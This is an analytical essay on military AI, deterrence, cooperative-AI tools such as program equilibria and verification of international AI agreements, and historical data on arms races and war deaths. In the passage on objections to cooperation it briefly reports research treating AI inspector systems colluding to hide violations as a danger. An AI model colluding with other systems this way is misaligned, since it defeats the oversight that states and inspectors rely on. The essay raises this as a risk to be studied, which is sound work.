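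Their model of an invasion has ten points on a border where an attacker might break through. Each point has room for at most one unit of troops from each side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. Each defending unit stops two attacking units. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where a tenth of a unit of defenders stops 0.2 and the other 0.8 gets through. If each side has five units, every point has half a unit of defenders, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can fit there.

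A second model covers cyberattacks that exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers and users. An attacker and a defender search separately among ten flaws, and the attacker can use any that only it finds. The table applies both models to cases where the two sides put in equal effort.

| Effort by each side | Attacking force that breaks through | Usable flaws the attacker expects to have |
|---|---|---|
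| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Attackers benefit from gaps in defences, but a defender with enough resources eventually closes them all. This result depends on the number of gaps being limited. If programmers add new flaws faster than defenders find the old ones, defenders may never reach the later stage that favours them. However, AI tools might tend to find the same flaws for both sides, which would help defenders sooner.

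Missile attacks may never reach a stage that favours defence. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time and each side fires 10, two missiles get through on average, and if each side fires 100, 20 get through. Defenders can't easily fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drone swarms might do better, because drones can coordinate, hover and stop several attackers in turn, but they consider this far from certain.

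They decline to say how this affects the likelihood of war, with good reason, since the effect could go either way. If new weapons raise the chance of winning for whoever attacks first, they narrow the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. But the same weapons could also make total victory and total defeat more likely compared with small gains. Fearon argues that this could discourage war, since states that care most about surviving would avoid the gamble.

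Severity may change in the opposite direction to likelihood. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence is very strong, because they can keep the peace with little military spending. When attack is very strong, war is likely but tends to be short and relatively cheap. States do worst in between, where deterring an attack requires heavy spending and any war is large. AI that moved the world from strong defence toward an even balance could therefore do more harm than AI that made attacking extremely easy. We can't tell from the model where the world is on this scale now.

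### Testing deterrence

A state can deter an attack by lowering the attacker's chance of success or by threatening punishment that raises the attacker's cost. Suppose A holds 40 of the territory in the first example. Fighting is worth 50 to A, so it has reason to demand more. If B's defences cut A's chance of winning from 60% to 40%, fighting is worth only 30, and A has no reason to attack. Threatening enough destruction to raise A's cost from 10 to 30 would have the same effect.

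Punishment is harder to judge because it makes war less likely by making it worse. It reduces expected deaths only if it cuts the likelihood of war by a larger factor than it raises severity. The table shows this test applied to a hypothetical weapon that quadruples a war's death toll.

| Case | Yearly chance of war | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one war in a century |
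|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the weapon | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 | 63% |
| Deterrence halves the chance | 0.5% | 4 million | 20,000 | 39% |
| Break-even | 0.25% | 4 million | 10,000 | 22% |

The last column assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. People living under the halved risk would probably see a century of peace and conclude that the weapon had worked, even though it had doubled the expected toll. Data on past wars can help test deterrence, but a long peace alone can't show whether it works.

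Accidents make the test harder to pass. Suppose the original 1% consists of a 0.8% chance of a deliberate war and a 0.2% chance of an accidental one. Punishment doesn't prevent accidents, so it has to cut the chance of a deliberate war from 0.8% to 0.05% to reach the break-even point. If automation also raises the chance of an accidental war to 0.3%, even deterring every deliberate attack isn't enough.

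The test is much easier to pass if the new weapon adds little to the death toll of a war that would have been terrible anyway. If a great-power war would kill 10 million people without military AI and 12 million with it, cutting the likelihood of war by just over a sixth is enough. Supporters of deterrence can reasonably argue that nuclear weapons have already made the worst wars about as deadly as they can be, so AI could strengthen deterrence without making those wars much deadlier.

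AI is hard to use as a deterrent because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. A capability that depends on secrecy can make a war deadlier without making anyone more reluctant to start it. AI that visibly strengthens a state's ability to retaliate is more likely to deter an attack.

### Could military AI save lives?

Mishra and colleagues describe how AI could make strikes more accurate. Software can combine data from many sensors to spot civilians passing near a target or recognise the symbols on humanitarian sites, and then pause the attack. If it works, each strike should kill fewer bystanders.

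Commanders may respond to more precise targeting by ordering more strikes. A hundred strikes that each kill five civilians kill 500. If better targeting lowers the toll to two per strike, but faster targeting lets commanders order 300 strikes, 600 civilians die. Greater precision therefore reduces civilian deaths only if the number of strikes grows by a smaller factor than deaths per strike fall. Commanders can also use accurate systems to kill more enemy soldiers, whose deaths add to the severity of a war. Civilian harm observed in recent wars is better evidence than this arithmetic about which effect is larger.

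Better information could prevent wars as well as mistakes during them. In the first example, if B learned about A's secret AI, it would offer up to 95 and the two could make peace. The benefit is greatest if both sides learn the same things. Information that only one side has can widen the gap between their estimates, and information about where a rival keeps its nuclear weapons makes a first strike more tempting. Pruet and colleagues also warn that better information can make a state confident of victory and so encourage it to take risks. Monitoring whose results both sides can see is therefore safer than better spying by one of them.

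Stronger defence has the best theoretical support of the three. It lowers an attacker's chance of success without threatening anyone's cities, and in Bressler and colleagues' model everyone is best off when defence is very strong. The main difficulty is reaching that level of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models suggest that attackers may benefit before defenders do, and a missile shield that protects a state from retaliation can make it more willing to strike first. Counter-drone guns around a power station mostly avoid this problem, because they protect the people who depend on the station and are of little use in an invasion.

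## Theory: how cooperative AI could offset the danger

Cooperative AI would help rivals find and keep a deal that both prefer to war, whereas defences lower an attacker's chance of winning. In the bargaining model, rivals can fail to reach such a deal because they disagree about who would win, or because neither can trust the other's promises. Dafoe and colleagues divide cooperative skill into four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The first two mainly help rivals resolve their disagreement, while the last two help them trust each other's promises.

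### Understanding

Understanding here means working out what another party believes, wants and can do. It could help prevent wars that start because one government misjudges what another would fight for. For example, a program could go through decades of a rival's speeches, budgets and troop movements to estimate how much its leaders value a disputed island compared with access to a market. Negotiators could then look for a trade that suits both sides.

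Such a program would have few past crises to learn from, and a rival that knew about it could stage exercises to mislead it. Neither government would have much reason to trust estimates from the other's software, so they could still disagree about their relative strength. A jointly run system might solve this, but both sides would have to give it honest data.

Better understanding can even undermine cooperation. Suppose two players meet exactly ten times, and each can gain a little by cheating. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because nothing follows it. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning leads them to cheat from the start. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this reasoning breaks down if each player is less sure what the other knows about the game's length, which makes cooperation possible.

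### Communication

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow set up their hotline afterwards. Machine translation could reduce the remaining delay, which would help most when a clash starts by accident. Sealed recorders inside autonomous weapons could also help. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that tamper-proof recordings from self-driving cars could serve as evidence after a crash. A similar record from a weapon might convince a government that a software fault caused a strike, rather than an order, but the army sharing it would have to accept that the recording might reveal how its sensors work.

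However, speed does not prevent lying. Cryptographers have a partial solution, which Dafoe and colleagues call structured transparency. A computation uses private information for one agreed purpose and reveals nothing else. Suppose two states are dividing territory worth 100. A would accept as little as 55, and B would let A have up to 65, but both keep their limits secret. Each enters its limit into a program, which outputs the midpoint, 60, if a deal is possible and otherwise reveals nothing.

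The program keeps their information private, but it doesn't stop them from lying. If A claims that it needs 63, the midpoint rises to 64 and A gains 4. If B also exaggerates and claims that it can concede only 57, the program finds no deal, although one exists.

Researchers in mechanism design look for rules under which participants do best by being honest, and machine learning has helped them find approximate solutions for auctions, voting and matching. These settings usually have an authority that makes everyone follow the rules. States have no such authority above them, and these methods can't check a state's claim about a secret weapon.

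### Commitment

Even perfect information doesn't solve a commitment problem. Game theorists often illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to arm or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs here are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

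Arming raises each side's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so both arm and get 1, although both would get 3 if they held back. A one-sided promise doesn't help, because if A binds itself to hold back, B arms and gets 4. But if A can bind itself to hold back if and only if B does, B gets 3 by holding back and 1 by arming, so holding back is its best choice.

Making such a conditional promise is difficult when both sides choose at the same time. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how computer programs can do it. Each player submits a program that will choose on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code. Both players submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical to it and arms otherwise.

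The texts match, so both programs hold back and each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program arms and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so the pair is an equilibrium. This holds even though the players meet only once and can't punish each other later. A pair of programs that always arm is also an equilibrium, so the method makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

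Matching texts is a fragile test, since one extra space in either program would start an arms race. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops programs that can cooperate without identical code. Such a program searches for a proof that its opponent will hold back, and holds back only if it finds one.

When two of these programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both programs hold back". If it has a proof, each program will find the proof and hold back, which makes the statement true. The theorem then implies that a proof exists, so both programs cooperate, provided they can search far enough to find it.

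*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler alternative. The program holds back unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends after about 20 steps on average. The last simulated program holds back, and the others copy it. An opponent that always arms would gain an advantage 5% of the time and average a payoff of 1.15, far less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

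### Why states are not programs

Some institutions resemble programs, since they publish rules that others can read. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analysed mathematical models of such institutions. They found some designs that cooperate where one might expect them to defect, and others that defect where one might expect them to cooperate. So governments might not be able to predict the outcome even if they could read each other's rules in full.

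Real governments are also much harder to read than programs. A constitution doesn't state what a president will do in a crisis, and no outsider can check that a published military doctrine matches the secret one. Tennenholtz's players can't change their programs after submitting them, but a government can change its mind, or voters can replace it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing source code may be impractical even for software agents. It could be disastrous for an army, because a rival could use a missile defence system's code to learn how to fool it.

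Partial transparency may still help programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma between programs with incomplete information about their opponents. Making the programs more transparent allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in an evolutionary simulation, where successful programs became more common.

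States could use software to enforce part of an agreement. For example, two governments might each pay a deposit into a contract that automatically compensates one if inspectors report that the other has violated the agreement. But the contract would be only as reliable as the inspectors' reports.

The more an AI breakthrough could change the balance of power, the better verification has to be. Suppose both states in the table have agreed to hold back, and B considers arming in secret. If inspectors miss it, B gets 4. If they catch it immediately, A arms too and B gets 1. If the probability of being caught is *q*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 3 B gets from complying when *q* is greater than one-third. If secret arming would give B a decisive advantage worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need to catch it more than 78% of the time.

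### Checking an agreement on AI

Many rules that states might want to check concern frontier AI, the most capable models, which developers train on thousands of specialised chips. An agreement could, for example, require developers to test every such model for its ability to help build weapons of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, breaks verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers produced their declared models in the way they claim, that those models follow the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

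They propose six layers of checks, which draw on different kinds of evidence.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | A rival may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined read the traffic between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
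| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether chips did more work than their owner declared | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations in private | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted signals reveal violations | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

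Several unreliable layers can be effective together. If each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, three layers would catch it 78% of the time and all six 95% of the time. The 40% figure is invented, and the failures might not be independent, because a government that controlled both the buildings and the employees could defeat several layers at once. Cheats would also exploit whichever task inspectors perform worst, so excellent monitoring of known data centres is of little use if hidden ones are easy to build.

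Baker and colleagues think states could fairly quickly set up the three layers that rely on people. They expect determined cheats to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that some AI chips can run work in a protected area that even their owner can't tamper with, but current versions don't support work spread across several chips. A frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips.

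Other researchers want to avoid relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre as time-stamped hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The inspector learns nothing about a model from the hashes. If there is a later dispute, the owner has to show that its declared work matches the hashes.

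Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. If a developer had falsified 2% of its training steps, checking 100 random steps would expose at least one false step 87% of the time. This works only if the developer can't rewrite the records after learning which steps will be checked, and the hashes would prevent such changes.

A chip's electricity use can provide another check. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip during different kinds of work, including training disguised as ordinary use of a finished model. A real data centre would have thousands of chips and an owner with a strong motive to hide how they were being used.

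### Finding hidden chips

Hidden data centres are probably the hardest problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding unknown ones. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100-class chips, which uses about 10 megawatts of power. The main sign is its cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container.

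The limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single open-source study, whose classifier found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study's sites weren't deliberately hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Ownership records narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest. About a million chips would then remain unaccounted for, enough for roughly a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

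New chips are much easier to track than old ones. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and search only for those sold before the agreement began. An earlier agreement would leave fewer untracked chips to find. Waiting also makes inspection harder because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer chips, so smaller sites, which are harder to find, become dangerous.

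These methods work less well for military AI. Baker and colleagues say states could verify some limits on military frontier models, such as restrictions on training with weapons data. But they acknowledge that small models are often enough for narrow military purposes. A targeting program for a cheap drone might need so few chips that no inspector would notice its training, and counting the drones wouldn't reveal how autonomous they are. The best-developed verification proposals therefore cover a possible race for frontier AI much better than they cover the drones in the Pentagon's 2027 request.

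Detection also has to lead to consequences, because even perfect detection wouldn't deter B if A would do nothing after catching B. Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how governments would respond to a violation, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Institutions

Institutions are the rules and organisations that keep cooperation going after the first agreement. They address the lack of a higher authority to punish states that break their word. One method is to link separate dealings, so that a state that cheats in one area loses benefits in others. Dafoe and colleagues give negotiations in the World Trade Organization as an example.

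AI could help design such rules. Negotiators might specify what they want from an arms treaty, and a program could test thousands of combinations of inspection schedules and penalties on simulated states. The results would depend on how closely the simulated states resembled real ones. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that rules designed by machine learning may perform better but be harder to understand. Parliaments would probably hesitate to ratify a treaty whose penalties nobody could explain. States would also still have to supply the power to enforce the rules.

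### The optimists' case

The best argument for cooperative AI is that it could make previously impractical agreements worthwhile. In the arms-spending model, an agreement that protected half of all output was worth 25 to each of two states.

| Cost of monitoring | Result |
|---|---|
| 60 | Not worth it, even if the states share the cost |
| 40 | Worth it if they share the cost, but neither will pay alone |
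| 20 | Worth it for either state alone |

If AI cut the cost from 60 to 20, it would make the agreement worthwhile and end the argument over who pays. Much of monitoring is reading satellite images, shipping records and computer logs, which software can increasingly do. AI could also make negotiation cheaper by searching through many packages of concessions for one that both sides prefer.

A small investment in cooperative AI could also help many countries, because software can be reused at almost no extra cost. A program that compares data-centre logs with declarations, for example, could serve any of the 18,528 pairs of countries among the United Nations' 193 members. However, each data centre would still need its own sensors, taps and inspectors, so verification would cost far more than translation.

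Dafoe and colleagues also hypothesize more broadly that gains add up when everyone becomes better at cooperation but tend to cancel out when everyone becomes better at coercion, much as two chess players who take the same lessons stay evenly matched. They concede that the cancelling is less certain for destructive abilities, but they think deterrence often achieves it. They cite nuclear weapons as evidence, though a long peace alone is weak evidence for deterrence.

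### Objections and replies

Most of these tools work only if both sides adopt them, and neither side wants to go first. An assurance contract could help, because it binds its signatories only once enough others have signed. Some American states, for example, have promised their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only if enough other states do the same. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* raises the possibility of similar contracts for nuclear disarmament.

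Assurance contracts remove the risk of committing first, but they don't give a state that expects to win the race a reason to join. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and cybersecurity preserve America's lead. An American government that believed this would have little reason to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

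Cooperation can also harm outsiders. Allies that share targeting data fight better together, which makes their rivals less safe. The same problem could arise among AI inspectors. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between programs as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other could collude to hide violations. States might therefore want to make their commitments transparent to each other while limiting what their automated inspectors know about each other.

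Dafoe and colleagues reply that if cooperative skill spreads widely, the benefits to those who cooperate will probably outweigh the harm to those they exclude. This is plausible for translation, which almost anyone can use, but less convincing for tools that one alliance keeps to itself.

A more serious problem is that commitment devices make threats as credible as promises. Tennenholtz proved that his programs can sustain any outcome, fair or extortionate, in which each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the table above, that minimum is 1. The two states could therefore submit a program under which B always holds back while A arms 60% of the time. A would average 3.6 and B only 1.2, but B couldn't do better by refusing, because A's program would then always arm.

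Dafoe and colleagues ask whether devices that need everyone's consent, such as legal contracts, might favour cooperation over coercion. They probably do to some extent, but a frightened state may consent to an unfair contract. A safer design would restrict what the device can do. A lock that can only switch off AI chips is less useful for threatening an attack than a system that can launch missiles. A government that controlled the lock alone could still use it as a weapon, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

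### When an offset would work

To offset the danger, cooperative AI has to reduce the risk of war between states that might fight. Suppose military AI raises the yearly chance of a major war from 1% to 1.5%, and the death toll of such a war stays the same. The table shows how much cooperative AI would have to reduce the risk in the rivalries it covers to bring the total back to 1%.

| Share of the risk covered | Reduction needed there |
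|---|---|
| All | 33% |
| Half | 67% |
| A third | 100% |
| A tenth | Impossible |

Tools that only friendly countries adopt are therefore unlikely to be enough, however well they work. If military AI also makes wars deadlier, cooperative AI has to achieve more in every row.

The tool also has to match the cause of the danger. Better communication can help two governments that misjudge each other's strength, but it can't stop a declining state from attacking out of fear of its rival's future power, because that state needs a promise it can believe. Verification can make promises credible only if both states would prefer mutual limits to winning the race, if inspectors are likely to catch cheating before it brings a decisive advantage, and if the victim can still respond effectively. Inspections must also not reveal information that makes a first strike much easier, which is a real concern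 when inspectors map a rival's data centres.

Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. Governments usually become interested in limiting a weapon after it has frightened them, but by then thousands of small sites may be able to produce it. Developing and testing verification tools beforehand would at least let governments act quickly if they came to want limits.

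## Historical data: arms build-ups, deaths in war and effects that lasted

In theory, a military build-up can deter an attack or provoke one. Researchers have studied wars fought since 1816 to find out which happens more often. Their data cover armed forces in general, not AI. Their answers differ, partly because some study arms races between rivals and others study each country's military budget.

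### Arms races and war

The earliest statistical studies tested whether disputes in which one state threatened or used force against another became wars more often when the two had been in an arms race. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace found that they did, about twenty times as often. Paul Diehl couldn't reproduce Wallace's measure of an arms race, and critics objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many separate cases. In his own count, published in 1983, Diehl found a difference small enough to be due to chance.

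Susan Sample tried several measures of arming and several sets of disputes in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997). She found a link between arming and war with all of them, and leaving out disputed cases from the world wars made little difference. The last row below uses Diehl's measure with a larger set of disputes.

| Study | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
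|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

These studies can't detect the most successful deterrence, because an arms race that frightened two rivals out of ever having a dispute wouldn't appear in the table. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoided this problem by identifying arms races among rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars. The link to war remained in a statistical model that accounted for hostility as a possible cause of both the arming and the fighting.

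Some of the link may still come from danger leading governments to arm, though, because hostility is hard to measure and governments have most reason to arm when they expect a fight. Arms races also preceded only 13 of the 79 wars between 1816 and 1992, so most wars had other causes even if every one of those races caused its war.

### Military budgets and conflict since 1948

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) reach a more favourable view of military spending in *Military Spending and War*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. They combine the military budgets of 161 countries over 75 years with data on 299 armed conflicts, including any that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. They estimate how likely a country was to be in conflict up to 20 years after its budget rose. To do this, they compare each country with itself at other times, and adjust for changes that affected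 the whole world in a given year and for whether the country was fighting the year before.

The table shows what happened, on average, when military spending was 12% higher, a typical yearly change. The percentages are relative, so a 2.4% fall from the average 26% chance of being in conflict is about 0.6 percentage points.

| Outcome | Change with 12% more spending |
|---|---|
| Any conflict, same year | Close to zero |
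| Any conflict, long run | −2.4% |
| Conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, long run | −4.4% |
| Conflict between states, long run | No clear effect |
| Civil conflict, long run | −2.2% |
| Any conflict, democracies only, long run | −3.6% |
| Any conflict, autocracies only, long run | +0.8% |
| Yearly battle deaths in a conflict, if its participants together spend 12% more | +1.8% |

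The same-year estimate's margin of error runs from about 0.5% less conflict to 0.9% more, so it doesn't rule out that higher spending provokes slightly more conflict. The estimate also depends on including recent decades. When Benmelech and Monteiro ended the data in 1997 or earlier, higher spending went with more conflict.

The long-run benefit is small. A country that raised its military budget by 12% every year for ten years would roughly triple it, and its chance of being in conflict would fall by 8.3%, from 26% to about 24%.

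Governments often spend more on their militaries because they expect conflict, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore think the true effect on conflict is at least as favourable as their estimates. They say their long-run estimates are not causal, although they write in their abstract that higher spending leads to less conflict. Other biases could make spending look more beneficial than it is. For example, if a government kept its military budget high for years after a war while the danger faded for unrelated reasons, researchers might wrongly attribute the peace to the spending.

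The benefit is also almost entirely a reduction in civil conflict. Governments that spend more seem to face fewer rebellions, but this is little evidence about a war between great powers. In a separate analysis of pairs of countries, joint spending had no clear effect on direct wars between them. But when the count also included indirect conflict, such as supporting the other country's enemies, an 11% increase in joint spending was associated with about 5% less conflict ten years later. That analysis left out pairs that had never fought, including any that had stayed at peace because of their weapons. When Benmelech and Monteiro included every pair, they found no clear effect.

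Deterrence reduces expected deaths only if it makes war rarer by more than it makes war deadlier, and the estimates allow a rough test of this. If conflict became 2.4% less likely and 1.8% deadlier, expected deaths would fall by only about 0.6%. The two figures come from different samples and periods, so the difference is too small to mean much.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gibler and colleagues. A government that strengthens its army could discourage rebels and also alarm a neighbour into an arms race. American and Chinese competition over military AI looks more like an arms race than an effort to discourage rebels, so the studies of rivals are probably the better guide to it, although their data end in 1993 and include few pairs in which both sides had nuclear weapons. De Coning and Sandvik (2025), in *Preparing for the wrong war?*, accept that sustained build-ups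 raise the statistical risk of war but stress that cooperation and economic interdependence can reduce it.

### The distribution of war deaths

Wars differ enormously in size, so their frequency is only part of what matters. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether deaths in wars between states follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. If Americans' heights followed such a pattern with the same average as today, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

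The test covered 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, gives the result for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to

*x*⁻¹·⁵³

This exponent of 1.53 describes wars of one particular size. To find the chance of a war of at least that size, we subtract 1 and use 0.53. Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore 10⁰·⁵³, or about 3.4, times as rare, with a range of 2.9 to 4.0 given Clauset's margin of error of 0.07. Using 1.53 by mistake would make them seem 34 times as rare.

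| Battle deaths | Wars at least this deadly, out of 1,000 above 7,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1,000 |
| 70,000 | 295 |
| 700,000 | 87 |
| 7 million | 26 |

A few large wars account for most war deaths. Wars that kill ten times as many people are 3.4 times as rare, so in total they account for about three times as many deaths. According to Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, the median war between states killed 7,900 people in battle and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. The 38 wars between states since 1946 averaged 93,334 battle deaths, or about 3.5 million in total, so the Second World War killed nearly five times as many people as all of them combined.

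Clauset estimates that, if this pattern continues, there is a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. A simple calculation from the published exponent gives 37%, with a range of 23% to 55% across the exponent's margin of error. The model doesn't account for nuclear weapons or AI, and the pattern can't hold for arbitrarily large wars because the number of people is finite.

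Counts of battle deaths leave out much of the harm from war. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* reports that between 1990 and 2017, countries in conflict had 1,273 civilian deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with 962 in other countries. Battle deaths averaged only 19 per 100,000. War didn't cause the whole gap of 311, because countries in conflict are often poorer to begin with, but even a tenth of it would exceed the deaths in battle.

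Wars become large mostly by escalating. Clauset and colleagues compared battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating. A war's duration explained only about 15% of the variation in its size.

Military AI that made escalation slightly easier could therefore increase deaths a lot even if the number of wars stayed the same. However, the evidence on wars between states is thin, with only 18 conflicts that lasted more than a year. Yearly figures also can't show escalation over hours or days, where automated decisions would probably matter most.

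### Has war become less deadly?

The decades after 1945 look peaceful compared with the ones before. A war with at least 26,625 battle deaths began about every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939, but only about every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as quiet as the second period. He calculated that the quiet would have to last about a century beyond 2003 to be good statistical evidence that the risk had changed.

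Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, found that the gaps between conflicts also follow a power law. We should therefore expect very long quiet periods even if the states involved have not become more peaceful.

Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that war has not become less deadly. He compared battle deaths with the populations of the warring countries and found no downward trend. In his view, wars still have as much potential to escalate as they did in the nineteenth century, and the world has so far been lucky.

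Steven Pinker had argued the opposite in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He divided deaths by world population, which makes recent wars look smaller. A war that kills a million people kills one in 2,000 if the world population is two billion, but one in 8,000 if it is eight billion. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes everyone on earth contributes equally to every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

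Pinker's measure shows how likely an average person was to die in war, while Braumoeller's shows how destructive wars are for the countries that fight them. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård also found some support for a real decline. They used wars of all sizes instead of only the largest and concluded that wars most likely became smaller from about 1950. The data are thus compatible with a modest decline, but it isn't safe to assume that wars as large as the largest won't happen again.

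This debate also suggests that AI's effect on war would be hard to measure. If it takes more than a century to confirm that large wars have become much less frequent, a moderate increase due to AI could go unnoticed for generations.

### Could early investment have lasting effects?

Early investment in military AI could affect the far future by contributing to a catastrophic war, leaving behind arsenals and doctrines that later leaders keep, permanently diverting resources to military competition, or destroying trust that rivals need to solve other problems. One general reason for doubt is Clauset's view that people shape particular wars but seem to have less influence on the long-run pattern (quoted in University of Colorado Boulder, 2018).

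Wars do lasting economic damage. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, studied 135 conflicts and found that national output fell by 12% on average and had not recovered after a decade. Over longer periods, cities can recover well from physical destruction. Davis and Weinstein found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that most Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War returned to their former relative size within about 15 years.

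Some of that war's political effects have lasted longer. Korea is still divided roughly along the line where Soviet and American troops met in 1945, and the main victors still hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. But none of these cases shows whether humanity could recover from a war that killed most people.

Distrust can last for more than a century. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that people whose ancestors suffered most from slave raids trust their relatives, neighbours and local governments less today. The slave trade lasted for centuries and set neighbours against each other, so it was very different from an arms race. Trust between states can recover quickly. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, yet they began pooling control of their coal and steel in the early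 1950s.

The evidence that arms build-ups divert resources permanently is weaker. A UN report quoted by de Coning and Sandvik warns that military spending can lock countries into military-centred policies "sometimes for decades", partly because it creates groups with an interest in keeping budgets high. But military spending fell as a share of world output from the 1950s to the late 1980s, according to Benmelech and Monteiro, and total spending fell for about a decade after the Cold War.

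Military spending is rising again, by 14% in Europe and 8.1% in Asia in 2025. CFR's *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom* warns that the increase could raise governments' borrowing costs for a long time. Past budgets have both risen and fallen, so this rise could still reverse.

### Weapons that stayed and weapons that went

Nuclear weapons are the best example of an arsenal that lasted. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to roughly 12,000. South Africa dismantled its six weapons, but the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have kept theirs. The United States has divided its warheads among bombers, submarines and land-based missiles since around 1960, and it is now replacing all three with new models.

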